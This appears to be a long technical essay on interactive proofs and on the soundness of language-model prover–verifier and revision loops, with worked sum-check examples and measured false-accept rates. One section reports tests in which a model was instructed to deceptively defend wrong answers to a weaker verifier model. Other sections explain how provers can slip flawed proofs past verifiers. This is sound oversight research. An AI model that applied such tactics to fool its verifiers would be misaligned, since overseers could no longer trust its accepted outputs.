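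Babai and Moran present a result due to Ravi Boppana, Håstad and Stathis Zachos that two-message proofs for coNP alone would collapse the polynomial hierarchy. To prove a second-level claim of the form "there is a y such that, for every z, the pair passes", Merlin first sends y. The remaining claim about y is in coNP, so by assumption it has a two-message proof. The whole protocol has the form MAM, and the Collapse Theorem shortens it to AM.

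If every problem in PSPACE had a constant-message proof, so would every problem in coNP, because PSPACE contains coNP. Any second-level problem that begins with "there is" would then be in AM. Every problem in AM can also be written in the second-level form that begins with "for every", so these problems could be rewritten that way. The same rewriting would remove the extra alternations at all higher levels.

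It would be surprising if every coNP problem had an interactive proof with even a slowly growing number of rounds. Selman and Sengupta showed that if a fixed power of log n rounds were enough, a related hierarchy for exponential time would collapse to its third level. The best protocol they knew for coNP used a number of rounds proportional to n.

As of late 2026, nobody has proved that the polynomial hierarchy is infinite. If P, the class of problems that a deterministic program can solve in polynomial time, equals NP, then every level of the hierarchy equals P. A proof that the hierarchy is infinite would therefore prove that P ≠ NP. Lance Fortnow described the P versus NP problem as still open in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, a post on the blog Computational Complexity (3 December 2026). In *The Ultimate Karp-Lipton Collapse*, Hirsch and Volkovich (2026) show that the hierarchy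 collapses, but only under the unproved assumption that every problem in NP has polynomial-size circuits.

If the hierarchy is infinite, as expected, constant-message proofs do not cover PSPACE, but this has not been proved. Babai and Moran noted that proving AM smaller than PSPACE would also separate P from PSPACE. Standard beliefs in the field can also be wrong. In October, Moon reported in *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* (2026) that OpenAI's models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used conjecture about how slow any algorithm for satisfiability problems must be. Earlier that month, Fortnow had written in *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that none of the results in OpenAI's first large batch brought P versus NP any closer to a solution.

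### What many rounds make possible: the sum-check protocol

The sum-check protocol, which established in December 1989 that IP contains coNP, uses one round for each variable in a formula. It proves what a polynomial's values add up to over all ways of setting its variables to 0 or 1. A logical formula can be turned into a polynomial that equals 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false. For example, "a and b" becomes ab, and "not a" becomes 1 − a. The total is then the number of solutions, so the coNP claim that a formula has no solutions becomes the claim that the total is 0.

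Fluent Labs' *A Toy Example for Multivariate Polynomials (with three variables)* works through a small case:

g(x, y, z) = 2x³ + xz + yz

The four settings with x = 0 contribute 1 to the total and the four with x = 1 contribute 11, so the true total is 12. Suppose the parties do all their arithmetic modulo 101. The possible remainders form a finite field F with |F| = 101 elements.

In the first round, the prover leaves x as an unknown X and adds up g over the four settings of y and z. The result is

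8X³ + 2X + 1

The verifier checks that the polynomial's values at 0 and 1, which are 1 and 11, add to 12. It then draws a random number from the field, say 2, and sends it to the prover. At X = 2 the polynomial equals 69, so the prover now has to show that g(2, y, z) adds up to 69 over the four settings of y and z.

The prover replies with 34 + Y, and the verifier checks that 34 + 35 = 69. The verifier then draws 5 for Y, so the prover must now defend the value 39. The prover's last polynomial is 16 + 7Z, and the verifier checks that 16 + 23 = 39. The verifier draws 4 for Z, gets 44 from this polynomial, and accepts because its own computation of g(2, 5, 4) also gives 44.

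Now suppose the prover claims that the total is 13. It can't send the true first polynomial, because its values add to 12. The table shows one attempt to cheat, with the same random draws.

| Round | True polynomial | Prover's polynomial | Verifier's check | Draw | True value | Claimed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8X³ + 2X + 1 | 8X³ + 3X + 1 | 1 + 12 = 13 | 2 | 69 | 71 |
| 2 | 34 + Y | 34 + 3Y | 34 + 37 = 71 | 5 | 39 | 49 |
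| 3 | 16 + 7Z | 16 + 17Z | 16 + 33 = 49 | 4 | 44 | 84 |

The prover passes every check on the sums, but at the end the verifier finds that g(2, 5, 4) is 44, not 84, and rejects. In each round, the prover has to send a false polynomial to support the false value from the previous round. It avoids rejection only if the verifier draws a number at which the false polynomial agrees with the true one. In the table, the two agree only at 0. If the first draw had been 0, both polynomials would have given 1, and the prover could have answered honestly from then on.

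A cleverer prover can choose polynomials that agree at more points, but only up to a limit. Two different polynomials of degree at most d agree at no more than d elements of the field. The first polynomial has degree at most 3, and the other two have degree at most 1. Adding the chances of a lucky draw in each round gives, for every prover,

Pr[a false total is accepted] ≤ 3/|F| + 1/|F| + 1/|F| = 5/|F|

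With a field of 101 elements, this is just under 5%. With a prime near 2⁶¹, it is about two in a billion billion. *The Sum-Check Protocol* stresses that the verifier must know the degree limits before the protocol starts. A prover free to choose the degree could make a false polynomial agree with the true one almost everywhere. MIT's lecture notes *SumCheck* (2026) give the general bound m·d/|F| for a polynomial in m variables with degree at most d in each. For this example, with d = 3, that gives a looser bound of 9/|F|.

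The verifier could easily have added these eight values itself. With 100 variables, the sum has 2¹⁰⁰ values, but each round fixes one variable and halves the number of values in the sum, so the protocol needs only 100 rounds. The verifier evaluates the full polynomial just once.

The protocol depends on the order of the messages. A prover that knew the first draw would be 2 could send 8X³ + 69X + 69. Modulo 101, this polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add to 13, as the false claim requires, and its value at 2 is 69, which is the correct value. The prover would then have a true claim to defend and could be honest for the rest of the protocol, so revealing all the draws at once would make the protocol unsound. Arthur could compensate as in the Collapse Theorem, but that method no longer runs in polynomial time when the number of rounds grows with the number of variables.

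### What the iterations of a revision loop add

In the sum-check protocol, each reply commits the prover to a value that it has to defend in the next round. In a revision loop, the prover can instead abandon everything it wrote and submit a new proof.

Each verdict in Le Duc and Liberti's loop depends only on the theorem, the latest proof and new random numbers. If such a loop met the completeness and soundness conditions, a single message could replace the whole exchange. The prover would send the text with the highest chance of a YES, and the verifier would read it 15 times, with new random numbers each time, and accept if any reading gave a YES. No prover in the original loop could do better than submit that text every time, so the highest chance of acceptance is the same in both versions for every claim. The problem would therefore be in MA, which needs only one message from the prover.

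In theory, then, the iterations of this loop help the prover search but do not extend the range of claims it can prove.

The argument does not apply to the challenge loop, whose verifier keeps earlier replies and can base later questions on them, so that loop could in principle gain something from its rounds. But if its limit stayed at 12 turns for inputs of every length and it met the definition, the problem it decides would still be in AM, by the Collapse Theorem. A fixed limit is therefore allowed, but it probably leaves a loop with much less than the full power of IP.

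### One number and a growing family of inputs

All these classes describe how the resources needed grow with input length, while N = 15 is a setting in one program. GPT-5 can read only finitely many statements because its context window is limited, so in principle an enormous table of answers could decide all of them without a prover.

A single value of N also doesn't show how the limit would change for longer inputs. For a statement of 1,500 characters, N = 15 fits both a rule that always allows 15 iterations and a rule that allows one iteration per 100 characters. If the verifier remembers the exchange, the first rule limits the loop to problems in AM, while the second might allow it to solve problems outside AM.

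Strictly speaking, no loop is "in IP", because IP is a class of problems. The question is whether a loop is an interactive proof for some problem L, and it has an answer only once someone has specified:

- the problem L, including how statements are written and how their length n is measured;
- a single verifier program that handles every n, with a polynomial limit on its total running time;
- the iteration limit N(n) as a function of n;
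- which messages each party sees, which random bits stay private, and what the verifier decides when the limit is reached.

Completeness and soundness then have to hold for every n.

Even a complete answer might have little bearing on a system of fixed size. Fortnow makes the same point about P versus NP. P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use, or the two could differ while existing solvers work well on the problems people care about. Similarly, the Collapse Theorem guarantees a two-message version of a 29-message protocol, even if that version needs 10⁸⁴ random bits.

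For a particular system, an explicit bound is more useful. The 5/|F| bound applies to one polynomial, g, and one prime, 101, with no need to consider growing inputs. A comparable result for Le Duc and Liberti's loop would give a number ε and a maximum length such that no sequence of texts within that length gets a false theorem accepted in 15 iterations with probability above ε.

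## What an iteration limit does in a language-model loop

A higher iteration limit can make a loop more or less reliable, depending on how the loop combines the verdicts. In the graph protocol, the verifier repeats its test 15 times and accepts only if the prover passes every time, so a prover with a false claim has a 1 in 32,768 chance of being accepted. If the verifier instead let the prover try up to 15 times and accepted at the first pass, the same prover would be accepted with probability 1 − (1/2)¹⁵, or 99.997%.

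A revision loop follows the second rule. Le Duc and Liberti's loop stops at the first YES, so each extra iteration is another chance for the verifier to make a mistake.

### Fifteen chances to accept a flawed proof

Suppose the prover submits 15 flawed proofs, one after another, and the verifier passes each with probability 0.05. Then

Pr[at least one flawed proof passes] = 1 − 0.95¹⁵ ≈ 54%

Over 15 iterations, a verifier that catches 19 out of 20 flawed proofs is more likely than not to let one through. To keep that chance at 5%, it could pass only 0.34% of flawed proofs, or about 1 in 290.

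Le Duc and Liberti use two verifiers, and both must accept. If each passes a flawed proof 5% of the time and their errors are independent, both pass it with probability 0.0025, and the chance of accepting at least one of 15 flawed submissions falls from 54% to 3.7%. If the two always make the same mistakes, the chance stays at 54%. The real figure is probably in between. With an error correlation of 0.39, the average among the judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, it would be about 27%. When all nine judges in that experiment agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same individual accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time.

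Some systems combine both kinds of repetition. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) describes a revision loop that runs its verifier five times on a promising solution and accepts it only if it passes every time. If each reading had an independent 5% chance of missing the flaw, 15 flawed submissions would produce a false acceptance in about one in 200,000 runs. If the errors depended entirely on the proof, so that repeated readings always gave the same result, the chance of a false acceptance would again be 54%. The developers report that their verifier seldom misses a critical error and that a few more readings would very likely catch one it had missed, but they did not measure this. The rule also rejects more correct proofs, since a verifier that passes a correct proof 90% of the time would pass it five times in a row only 59% of the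 time if the readings were independent.

The 54% figure assumes that all 15 submissions are flawed and that each has a 5% chance of passing, whatever happened before. In a revision loop, that chance may rise or fall. It may rise because the prover receives the verifier's objections and can remove the visible fault without repairing the argument. If it rose by one percentage point per iteration, from 5% to 19%, the total chance of a flawed submission passing would be 86%. It may fall if the prover keeps submitting nearly the same argument and the verifier keeps correctly rejecting it, so that 15 attempts are not much riskier than one. If the chance of passing is at most 5% after every possible history, the total is at most 54%.

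A floor on the chance of error has the opposite effect. Cho and Sun (2026), in *When Should an AI Workflow Release?*, consider a loop that stops as soon as a single result looks good enough. If a misleading result has probability at least cₜ at step t, whatever happened earlier, they prove that

Pr[the loop stops by step T] ≥ 1 − exp(−(c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T))

If the verifier has at least a 5% chance of accepting a flawed result at each step, the chance that it accepts one within 15 steps is at least 53%. With no limit on the number of steps, it is certain to accept one eventually, as long as its chance of error at each step stays above some fixed minimum, however small. Le Duc and Liberti suspected that their cap of N iterations kept the loop from being an interactive proof, but if their verifier has such a minimum, removing the cap would lead it to accept every false theorem eventually.

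The 5% is only an illustration, and Le Duc and Liberti's results don't fit a constant rate that high. Their loop produced nothing for 46 of the 66 conjectures about cyclic numbers. With a constant 5% chance of error, at most about 31 runs would be expected to produce nothing, even if the prover never found a correct proof. Either their verifier passes flawed proofs less often than this, or its mistakes are concentrated on a few conjectures. Some runs may also have ended early, because the system gives up after repeated server errors.

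### What a lower limit costs

A lower limit protects soundness but leaves more true theorems unproved, because GPT-5 often needs several attempts to prove one. With a limit of five, Le Duc and Liberti's loop would have solved two Olympiad problems instead of five and kept only ten of the 20 results on cyclic numbers. Le Duc and Liberti judged two of the arguments wrong. The lower limit would have excluded the one on conjecture 14, which passed at the sixth iteration, but not the one on conjecture 35, which passed at the third.

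The balance between gains and losses changes as the loop continues, because the easy theorems leave it first. Suppose an operator runs a loop on 100 theorems. For 50 of them, each submission has an even chance of being correct. The other 50 are beyond the prover, so every submission is flawed. The verifier passes all correct proofs and, independently each time, 5% of flawed ones. On average, the loop then accepts:

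| Iteration limit | Correct proofs accepted | Wrong proofs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 4 |
| 5 | 46 | 14 |
| 15 | 48 | 29 |

Raising the limit from 1 to 5 adds about 21 correct proofs and 10 wrong ones. Raising it from 5 to 15 adds about 1 correct proof and 16 wrong ones, because by then the prover can prove almost none of the theorems still in the loop.

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found this pattern in programming tasks. They had language models write programs until one passed a limited set of tests, then checked its correctness with a much larger set. The attempts were independent, with no feedback between them. A correct program scored 1, a wrong program that passed the limited tests received a penalty between 0 and 8, and a task with no accepted program scored 0. With a realistic penalty, the best number of attempts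 was often below ten, even if computing was free. For weak models and high penalties, the best number could be zero.

Weaker models' programs were also more likely to be wrong when they passed. As a result, some of these models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models, however many attempts they made. The models are now old, but the argument applies to any verifier that sometimes accepts wrong answers. Stroebl and colleagues make an exception for proof checkers, because if a checker never accepts a wrong proof, cost is the only reason to stop trying.

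For loops that end in a formal check, the main question is how many iterations they need. Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues (2025), in *The 4/δ Bound*, model a system that writes a program and verifies it in four stages. It has to generate code, get it to compile, find facts that stay true throughout each loop in the program, and convince a solver that the program is correct. Each attempt at a stage succeeds with the same probability δ, and the system retries until it does. A stage then takes 1/δ attempts on average, so

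expected number of iterations = 4/δ

This is 8 for δ = 0.5 and about 13 for δ = 0.3. For any δ above zero, the loop eventually finishes with probability 1.

An iteration limit set at the expected number of attempts would be too low. The loop needs four successes, so with δ = 0.5 and a limit of eight attempts, it would finish only 64% of the time. A limit of 15 would raise this to 98%, but if δ were 0.3, the same limit would be enough only 70% of the time.

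The result concerns termination and doesn't cover false acceptance, which the mathematical model leaves to the solver. It also depends heavily on δ being the same positive number for every task and every attempt. Dantas and colleagues take typical values of δ from published success rates, such as 0.543 for GPT-4's single-attempt repairs of security flaws. Such averages can hide tasks that a language model never solves. If a language model always succeeds on half the tasks and never on the rest, its average success rate is 0.5, but the loop runs forever on half the tasks. The 90,000 trials that support the bound confirm the arithmetic but don't test the assumption about δ. They are simulations that draw the number of attempts from the mathematical model's probability distribution, without running a language model.

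### A review that rejects at the first failure

Zhang and colleagues use the opposite stopping rule when a person questions a language model about a fixed claim. The review ends in rejection at the first failed check or when the budget of T rounds runs out.

Whoever designs the review has to justify two numbers for each check before it takes place:

- The false-pass bound q: if the claim is false and the person carries out the check correctly, it passes with probability at most q, however the model has answered so far.
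- The execution bound c: the person carries out the check correctly with probability at least c, whatever the model replies.

A false claim therefore fails each check with probability at least c(1 − q). Its chance of passing is at most

q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q)

This allows for the worst case, in which every check that the person gets wrong lets the false claim through.

The person keeps a running measure of the evidence, M, which starts at 1. Each passed check multiplies M by 1/q̄, and a failed check sets it to zero. The person accepts the claim when M reaches 1/δ. Here δ is the highest acceptable probability of accepting a false claim, whereas in the 4/δ bound it is a success rate.

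Suppose q = 1/2, c = 0.9 and δ = 0.05. Then q̄ = 0.55, and M has to reach 20. Five passes bring it only to 19.9, so a sixth is needed, which brings it to 36. If the person never made mistakes, q̄ would be 0.5 and five passes would be enough.

The soundness proof treats M like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 and stakes everything each round. If the claim is false, the next check multiplies M by 1/q̄ with probability at most q̄ and otherwise reduces it to zero. On average, then,

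E[Mₘ given everything so far] ≤ q̄ × Mₘ₋₁/q̄ = Mₘ₋₁

The expected value of M can never rise above its starting value of 1. Suppose the person stops as soon as M reaches 1/δ. That outcome alone contributes at least 1/δ times its probability to the expected value, so

(1/δ) × Pr[M ever reaches 1/δ] ≤ 1

The probability of ever accepting a false claim is therefore at most δ, whatever strategy the model uses. The last step is Ville's inequality. The proof doesn't require the rounds to be independent, and the strength of the checks can vary during the conversation, as long as the person fixes q before asking each question. The person can also stop early without weakening the guarantee, because the bound covers every round at which M could cross the threshold.

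The guarantee for true claims needs a third number, a, which is a lower limit on how often an honest model gives an adequate answer to a check. If a review without mistakes reaches the threshold within K rounds, and K is no more than T, then

Pr[a true claim is accepted] ≥ a₁c₁ × a₂c₂ × … × a_K c_K

In the example with six checks, a = 0.98 would give a guarantee of only 0.882⁶, or 47%. The actual rate could be higher, since a check may still pass after a mistake. But the formula shows how quickly small chances of error add up when every check has to succeed.

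### The shortest and longest certified reviews

Each additional check makes it harder for a false claim to survive, but it also gives a true claim another chance to fail. Zhang and colleagues call a review certified if their bounds keep the probability of accepting a false claim at or below δ and the probability of rejecting a true one at or below a second target, γ. The first target sets the shortest certified review and the second sets the longest. For a review of n checks, the conditions are

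q̄₁ × q̄₂ × … × q̄ₙ ≤ δ

a₁c₁ × a₂c₂ × … × aₙcₙ ≥ 1 − γ

The main example has q = 0.20, δ = 0.10, γ = 0.20 and a budget of 14 rounds. The model always answers adequately, and the person's execution bound starts at 0.985 and falls by 0.001 per round as they tire. One check is too few, because a false claim could pass it 21% of the time. Two checks reduce that to 4.5%, and the bounds guarantee that both error targets are met with anywhere from 2 to 11 checks. At 11 checks, a false claim has at most about one chance in 20 million of passing, but the person may reject a true claim almost 20% of the time. A twelfth check would raise that rejection rate to 22%, which is above the target γ.

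A longer review can also make each check less reliable if the reviewer has a fixed amount of effort to divide among the checks. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways of using the same effort to check the product of two 20 × 20 matrices. They want at most a 5% chance of accepting a wrong product (δ = 0.05) and at most a 10% chance of rejecting a correct one (γ = 0.10). Multiplying the matrices directly would expose any error if the reviewer did it perfectly, but Zhang and colleagues assume a 6.2% chance of a mistake, so their bounds do not certify this method. The bounds do certify five rounds of Freivalds' test, at 3.3% for accepting a wrong product and 8.9% for rejecting a correct one, although each round catches a wrong product only half the time.

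Five is the only number of rounds that works in this example. Four would leave the probability of accepting a wrong product at 6.5%, and six would push the probability of rejecting a correct one above 10%. The comparison shows that several weak checks can provide a better guarantee than one strong check, but this result depends on levels of mental effort that Zhang and colleagues assumed rather than measured. If direct multiplication were half as demanding as they assumed, it would be certified too.

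The conference schedule with 100 requirements is much harder to certify. With δ = 0.05 and a 90% execution bound, the 332 random checks it needs take 1,663 rounds if only a fifth of the questions are drawn at random and the organiser chooses the rest. With a budget of 20 rounds, the review would be useless because the organiser would accept no false claims but would also reject every schedule without conflicts.

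A larger budget wouldn't help this organiser. If the organiser may reject a good schedule at most 20% of the time, and each check is guaranteed to be executed correctly only 90% of the time, the review can have at most two checks, since 0.9³ is below 0.8. But the review needs at least 332 checks, so no length is certified. A review that long would work only if the organiser made no more than about one mistake per 1,300 checks.

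### From one review to an interactive proof

Corollary 1 of Zhang and colleagues states when this kind of review is an interactive proof in the standard sense. The verifier must be a single randomised program that runs in polynomial time for inputs of every length, and the number of rounds and the length of the messages must have polynomial limits. The conditions behind both guarantees must hold for every input length. There must also be a polynomial p such that, for inputs of length κ,

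(a₁c₁ × … × a_K c_K) − δ ≥ 1/p(κ)

The protocol is then an interactive proof with completeness at least the product and soundness error at most δ. If soundness holds only against polynomial-time provers, the protocol is an interactive argument. To apply the corollary to a loop with a human verifier, one would have to replace the human with a program or describe the human as one.

The gap between the two probabilities can be small because the verifier can repeat the whole review. In the example with six checks, a true claim gets through at least 47% of the time, which is less than the required 2/3, and a false one at most 5% of the time. If the verifier conducts five fresh reviews and accepts when at least two succeed, a true claim gets through at least 77% of the time and a false one at most 2.3% of the time. This works because the verifier fixes the number of reviews and the required number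 of successes in advance. If one success out of five were enough, a false claim could get through up to 23% of the time.

The guarantee covers one review of one claim. If the model changes its answer, a new review begins, and Zhang and colleagues state that their theorems do not control the error across repeated cycles of revision and review. If each review has up to a 5% chance of accepting a wrong answer, 15 reviews of 15 wrong answers would again allow a 54% chance of accepting at least one.

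An operator could close this gap by dividing the permitted error among the reviews beforehand. With 15 reviews and a total limit of 5%, each review could have a limit of 0.33%, which would raise its acceptance threshold from 20 to 300. In the example with q̄ = 0.55, the person would need ten passes instead of six. The increase is moderate because the evidence multiplies with each pass, but a true claim would have to survive four more checks. Le Duc and Liberti's loop can't use this remedy as it stands because nobody has a bound on how often GPT-5 passes a flawed proof.

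### When to release a revised answer

Cho and Sun try to obtain such a bound from past failures. They study systems that write an answer, score it and revise it, and they ask when the system has enough evidence to release its current answer. They want to limit releases on tasks that the system cannot reliably solve, which they call infeasible. If α is the permitted error, the target is

Pr[release, given an infeasible task] ≤ α

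They first run the system on other tasks, use a stricter test to identify its wrong answers, and keep the ones with the highest scores. When the system later gives a new answer a score S, they compare it with this pool of n failures:

p = (1 + number of failures that scored at least S) / (n + 1)

A small p means few failures have scored as well. A fixed function turns each p into a factor, which is above 1 when p is small and below 1 when p is large. The product of these factors is the evidence so far, and the system releases its answer when the evidence reaches 1/α. The proof is the same as for the human review. On an infeasible task, the evidence does not grow on average, so it rarely reaches the threshold.

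Cho and Sun tested the method on short Python programming tasks with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model. The model wrote ten programs per task. Thirty visible tests supplied each program's score, and 70 hidden tests determined whether it was correct. The pool held 170 failures, 24 of which had passed all 30 visible tests. Even a perfect score gave p = 25/171, or about 0.146, which is above α = 0.10, so no single score could justify release.

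With α = 0.10, the method released nothing on the 30 tasks for which none of the ten programs was correct. It released a program on 77% of the 148 other tasks, after about six attempts on average, and all these programs were correct. A simpler rule, which stopped once the score was high and stable, released a wrong program on seven of the 30 infeasible tasks. A rule based on the model's confidence did so on 23. The new method's zero out of 30 is encouraging but still compatible with a true error rate of nearly 10%. The guarantee also doesn't cover wrong answers on tasks that the system can solve. At the stricter setting of α = 0.05, one of the 110 programs released on such tasks was wrong.

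The proof requires that, on infeasible tasks, new scores are no more likely to be high than scores drawn from the pool, whatever has happened earlier in the run. Revision can violate this condition because each answer builds on the last. Cho and Sun show that if the probabilities differ from the assumed ones by at most ε at each step, and M is now the largest factor that one step can contribute, the limit after T steps becomes

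α(1 + Mε)ᵀ

With α = 0.10, M = 3 and ε = 0.01, the bound rises from 13% after ten steps to 44% after 50. An iteration limit therefore also protects against calibration errors.

One of their own examples shows how much the limit can matter. The task was to check whether a list of words follows a given pattern. The model's program was wrong, but it passed 29 of the 30 visible tests at each of the ten steps. Each time, the method multiplied the evidence by about 1.185, as if the repeated score were new information. After the tenth step the evidence was 5.5, below the threshold of 10, so the system released nothing. With a limit of 15 and the same score each time, it would have released the wrong program at the fourteenth step.

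## Proved guarantees and measured error rates

Nobody has proved a limit on how often a language-model verifier accepts a wrong answer, so the evidence about these verifiers comes from tests. A tester gives the verifier a set of wrong answers or flawed proofs and measures the share it accepts, called the false-accept rate. This rate can be low even when the soundness error is close to 1, so it doesn't reliably estimate that error.

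### An average and a maximum

Let a(x, P) be the probability that the verifier accepts a false claim x from a prover P. A test estimates the first of these quantities, and a soundness theorem limits the second:

false-accept rate = average of a(x, P) over the false claims and provers in the test

soundness error = largest a(x, P) over all false claims and all provers

A single persuasive text can make the soundness error large while barely changing the average error rate, as with the one flawed proof in 1,000 that a verifier accepted 95% of the time. But such texts may become common if the same trick works on other questions and provers learn to use it. The same verifier that accepted 2% of wrong answers in one test could then accept nearly all of them in the next.

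Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, ran a test that seems to contain such an argument. It uses 21 AI-written proofs, 11 valid and 10 invalid, of problems from First Proof, a set of ten research questions that mathematicians published as a challenge for AI. Sun first tried three ordinary ways of having GPT-5.4 or Codex 5.4 judge a proof: reading it as a whole, reading it strictly from sentence to sentence, and judging each sentence in a separate step. Averaged over three trials, they missed the flaws in 2.33, 2 and 1 of the ten invalid proofs. All three repeatedly accepted the same flawed proof by Aletheia, Google DeepMind's agent for mathematical research. Their average error was between 10% and 23%, but for this one text the chance of acceptance was apparently close to 1. (The claim here is that the text is a correct proof, which can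 be false even if the theorem is true.)

Sun's own method makes Codex 5.4 write out every step of the proof in more detail. A step counts as verified only if the model can support each outside theorem the step uses with a proof or a precise source. The method accepts the proof once every step is verified, and rejects it after confirming a flaw or making no progress in five attempts in a row.

This method rejected all 10 invalid proofs and accepted 8 of the 11 valid ones. The method that judged each sentence separately also gave 18 correct verdicts out of 21, but it accepted one invalid proof and nine valid ones. Overall accuracy therefore doesn't show how many invalid proofs each method accepted, which matters most for soundness. The first method rejected three valid proofs because they relied on conventions that specialists leave unstated. One of these proofs divides by matrix entries that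 could be zero under the stated definition, although experts in the field take them to be positive.

The set contains only 21 proofs, and the proofs and expert comments on them are public. Sun discarded any run in which First Proof appeared in the logs, but found that Gemini 3.1 Pro judged every proof correctly when asked only to look for flaws. Sun suspects that Gemini had learned from published discussions of these proofs.

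A false-accept rate also depends on whose mistakes the tester uses, as with the questions about medical images. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) reports abandoning a plan to use small, cheap models to judge proofs for its benchmark, because the models were either too inaccurate or strongly biased in favour of certain provers.

### What a measured rate supports

A test can show that a soundness error is large, by finding an argument that keeps working, but it can't show that one is small. It can still support a prediction about ordinary use. If a tester draws n wrong answers at random from those the verifier is going to meet, and the verifier accepts none of them, then with 95% confidence its average false-accept rate on such answers is at most

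1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 10, the 95% upper confidence bound on the false-acceptance rate is 26%. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 299 wrong answers with no acceptances. Sun's zero acceptances out of ten are therefore weak evidence even about the average rate. Strictly speaking, the formula doesn't apply to Sun's result, because Sun chose the proofs by hand.

The prediction holds only while the questions, the prover and the verifier stay the same. Sedoc and colleagues warn that companies can update the models they host without announcing it. Zhang and colleagues contrast their soundness theorem with a method that Geifman and El-Yaniv published in 2017. That method limits, with high probability, the error rate among the answers a system chooses to give, for new cases from the same source as the test cases. The soundness theorem limits the chance of accepting each individual false claim.

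Mathematicians who test these systems often report a different quantity, the share of accepted proofs that turn out to be wrong. *QED* reports that experts agreed with every acceptance by its verifier, an observed false-positive rate of 0. But the system had solved only five research projects, and a sample that small is compatible with up to 45% of its accepted proofs being wrong.

*TCSAlgBench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 398 problems taken from recent papers in theoretical computer science. GPT-5.5 judges each proof three times, and the majority verdict stands. One of the researchers checked ten accepted proofs and found them all correct, which by the same formula means that up to 26% of accepted proofs could still be wrong. The researchers also had Claude Opus 4.8 judge the same proofs. For one workflow, the number of problems with an accepted proof fell from 84 to 72.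 On at least 12 of those 84 problems, one of the two judges must be wrong about some proof, but the comparison doesn't show which judge.

### Prover–Verifier Deliberation on difficult questions

The most detailed measurements for a challenge loop come from Prover–Verifier Deliberation. Sedoc and colleagues ran three pairs of models once per question on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They also used 513 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a harder benchmark that covers many expert fields.

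Zhang and colleagues later sorted the results by whether the prover's first answer was right. In the table, "accepted" means that the verifier accepted an answer the prover had never changed.

| Questions | Prover and verifier | Wrong first answers accepted | Right first answers accepted | Share right before the exchange | Share right among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 47 (14.9%) | 101 of 151 (66.9%) | 76.3% | 93.5% |
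| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 2 of 45 (4.4%) | 83 of 153 (54.2%) | 77.3% | 97.6% |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Flash-Lite | 3 of 8 (37.5%) | 109 of 190 (57.4%) | 96.0% | 97.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 134 of 417 (32.1%) | 24 of 96 (25.0%) | 18.7% | 15.2% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 110 of 298 (36.9%) | 158 of 215 (73.5%) | 41.9% | 59.0% |

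On GPQA, the first two verifiers accepted right answers far more often than wrong ones, but they also rejected many right answers. The false-accept rates are imprecise because the provers made few mistakes. Seven out of 47 is compatible with a true rate of about 7% to 28%, and two out of 45 with about 1% to 15%.

On Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted wrong answers slightly more often than right ones. The difference is small enough to be chance, but either way, Haiku's acceptance was no evidence that an answer was right. Sedoc and colleagues think Haiku challenged the claims it partly understood and accepted the ones it could not assess at all, but they did not test this explanation. The stronger pair was better at telling right answers from wrong ones but still accepted more than a third of the wrong ones.

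All these provers were meant to answer correctly. Zhang and colleagues also ran two tests in which they gave Sonnet the correct answer and instructed it to defend a wrong one, without telling Haiku, the verifier. In the first, Sonnet chose a plausible wrong option to defend, and Haiku accepted it on 12 of the 198 questions (6.1%). In the second, they also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and instructed it to keep up a convincing defence. Haiku then accepted the wrong answer on 18 questions (9.1%), but the difference could easily be chance.

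Haiku accepted these deliberate falsehoods less often than Sonnet's honest mistakes. A likely reason is that the deception tests used all 198 questions, including many on which Haiku could easily recognise a wrong answer. The honest mistakes come from questions that were hard for Sonnet, and most of those are probably hard for Haiku too. With only 47 honest mistakes, the difference could also be chance. Either way, 9.1% is not an upper limit, because the tests cover only two strategies, as Zhang and colleagues point out, and neither involved searching for arguments that work specifically on Haiku.

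### Conflicting figures for Sonnet and Haiku

The published results for Sonnet and Haiku on GPQA disagree. In May 2026, Sedoc and colleagues reported that the pair accepted answers to 77% of the questions, and 84.2% of those answers were right. Under stricter instructions, which required Haiku to challenge Sonnet at least once, the pair accepted answers to 65% of the questions, and 89.9% were right. In September, Zhang and colleagues reported that the same pair accepted answers to 108 questions, or 55%, and 93.5% were right. The two papers agree on the other pairs in the table. Zhang and colleagues also drop a May result for a third pair on Humanity's Last Exam, because the records for that pair do not show when the prover changed its answer.

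The main text of the September paper attributes its GPQA results to the May work but doesn't explain why they differ from the May results. The May percentages imply that 152 of the 198 final answers were right under the standard instructions, and the September percentages imply 147. Either the figures come from different runs or the researchers scored the answers differently.

Haiku's false-acceptance rate differs by a factor of almost four between the published May and September figures, a much larger gap than the one between 84.2% and 93.5%. The May figures imply that 46 final answers were wrong and that Haiku had accepted 24 of them (52%) unchanged. In September, it accepted 7 of 51 wrong answers (14%).

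### When correct answers are rare

Gemini's verifier accepted three of the eight wrong answers it saw, which is a poor record, and yet 97.3% of the answers it accepted were right. The explanation is that 96% of the answers were right before it looked at them. If p is the share of submitted answers that are right, t the share of right answers that the verifier accepts and f its false-accept rate, then

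share of accepted answers that are right = p·t / (p·t + (1 − p)·f)

The best verifier in the table on this measure, GPT-5.4-mini, had t = 54.2% and f = 4.4%. If 77.3% of 1,000 answers were right, as on GPQA, it would accept about 419 right answers and 10 wrong ones, so 97.6% of the accepted answers would be right. If only 20 of the 1,000 were right, the same verifier with the same t and f would accept about 11 right answers and 44 wrong ones, so only 20% of the accepted answers would be right.

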